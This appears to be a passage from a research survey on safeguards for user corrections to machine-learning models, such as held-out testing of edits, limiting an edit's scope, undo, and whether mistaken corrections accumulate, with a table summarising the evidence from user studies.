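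The local gains are probably larger than therapists could expect on ordinary cases, because participants edited rules for cases where the network was wrong or they disagreed with it, which left plenty of room for improvement. Every participant also saw either a simpler or a richer preview, so the study doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no preview.

### Testing, limiting and undoing an edit

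The pooled edits failed a test that a developer could run before deploying them. The system would apply an edit to a copy of the model, measure the copy's performance on held-out cases, and accept the edit only if performance didn't fall.

The held-out labels have to come from someone other than the person making the edit. If the user in the invented example labelled them, a filter that matched all her judgements would score 100%, even if some were wrong. The held-out cases also need to differ from those used to calculate any score she sees, or she may overfit to them, as Wu and colleagues' participants did. And they shouldn't share a spurious cue with the training data, because that would favour the uncorrected model.

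Systems can also limit an edit's scope. An email filter could apply a correction first to one message, then to the user's other mail, and to everyone's mail only after the correction passes a test on other people's messages. RuleEdit's results support starting small, since edits that helped one patient could harm others. But if every correction stays local, each user has to correct the same mistake separately.

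Undo is useful for mistakes that get through, and it is simplest for edits stored outside the model, such as RuleEdit's rules. However, users have to notice the damage first. Wu and colleagues' participants saw their scores rise while results on new reviews didn't improve, so a system shouldn't rely on users to spot a decline.

People have tested some of these safeguards, though rarely on their own.

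| Safeguard | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Asking only when the person is likely to be right | None from live users. Pugnana and colleagues used recorded and simulated answers. |
| Global explanations as rules | None. Popordanoska and colleagues used simulated users. |
| An overview of the data | Suh and colleagues' participants found more errors with it. |
| Warnings when rules and model conflict | Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% among Lee and Teo's 21 participants. |
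| A score on held-out cases after each edit | It didn't protect Wu and colleagues' 25 participants, who saw scores from the same 100 cases every time. |
| A richer preview | It improved edits for one patient but made pooled edits worse. |
| Limiting an edit to one case or user | Lee and Teo compared local and pooled versions of people's edits, but only offline. |
| Undo | EluciDebug's users had it, but the study didn't measure its effect separately. |

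### Do errors build up over many rounds?

A wrong correction could do more damage over time because it can change which cases the user sees next. Suppose a user wrongly tells an email filter that "invoice" is a sign of junk. Real invoices start going to the junk folder, which she seldom opens, so she doesn't correct them. If the filter counts uncorrected messages as correctly sorted, each misfiled invoice reinforces the mistake.

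Nobody seems to have measured whether real users' corrections reinforce errors over weeks or months. Wu and colleagues came closest, because each participant's decisions changed the classifier that produced the next score. Across 56 decisions, accuracy on new reviews rose and fell instead of declining steadily. But the program chose the words before the first decision, so a mistake couldn't keep evidence against it from appearing, and the process took less than 20 minutes on average. Their simulations, which continued until the program had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, didn't show a general collapse either.

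Popordanoska and colleagues ran 100-round simulations in which the model's current state affected which cases came next. The simulated user sometimes overlooked the worst rule but never gave a wrong label, so the simulations show how long a model's own mistakes can stay hidden, not how a person's mistakes accumulate. Pesenti and colleagues held two sessions with no real update to the model between them. Lee and Teo evaluated their participants' edits offline, so no therapist worked with a model that her own edits had changed.
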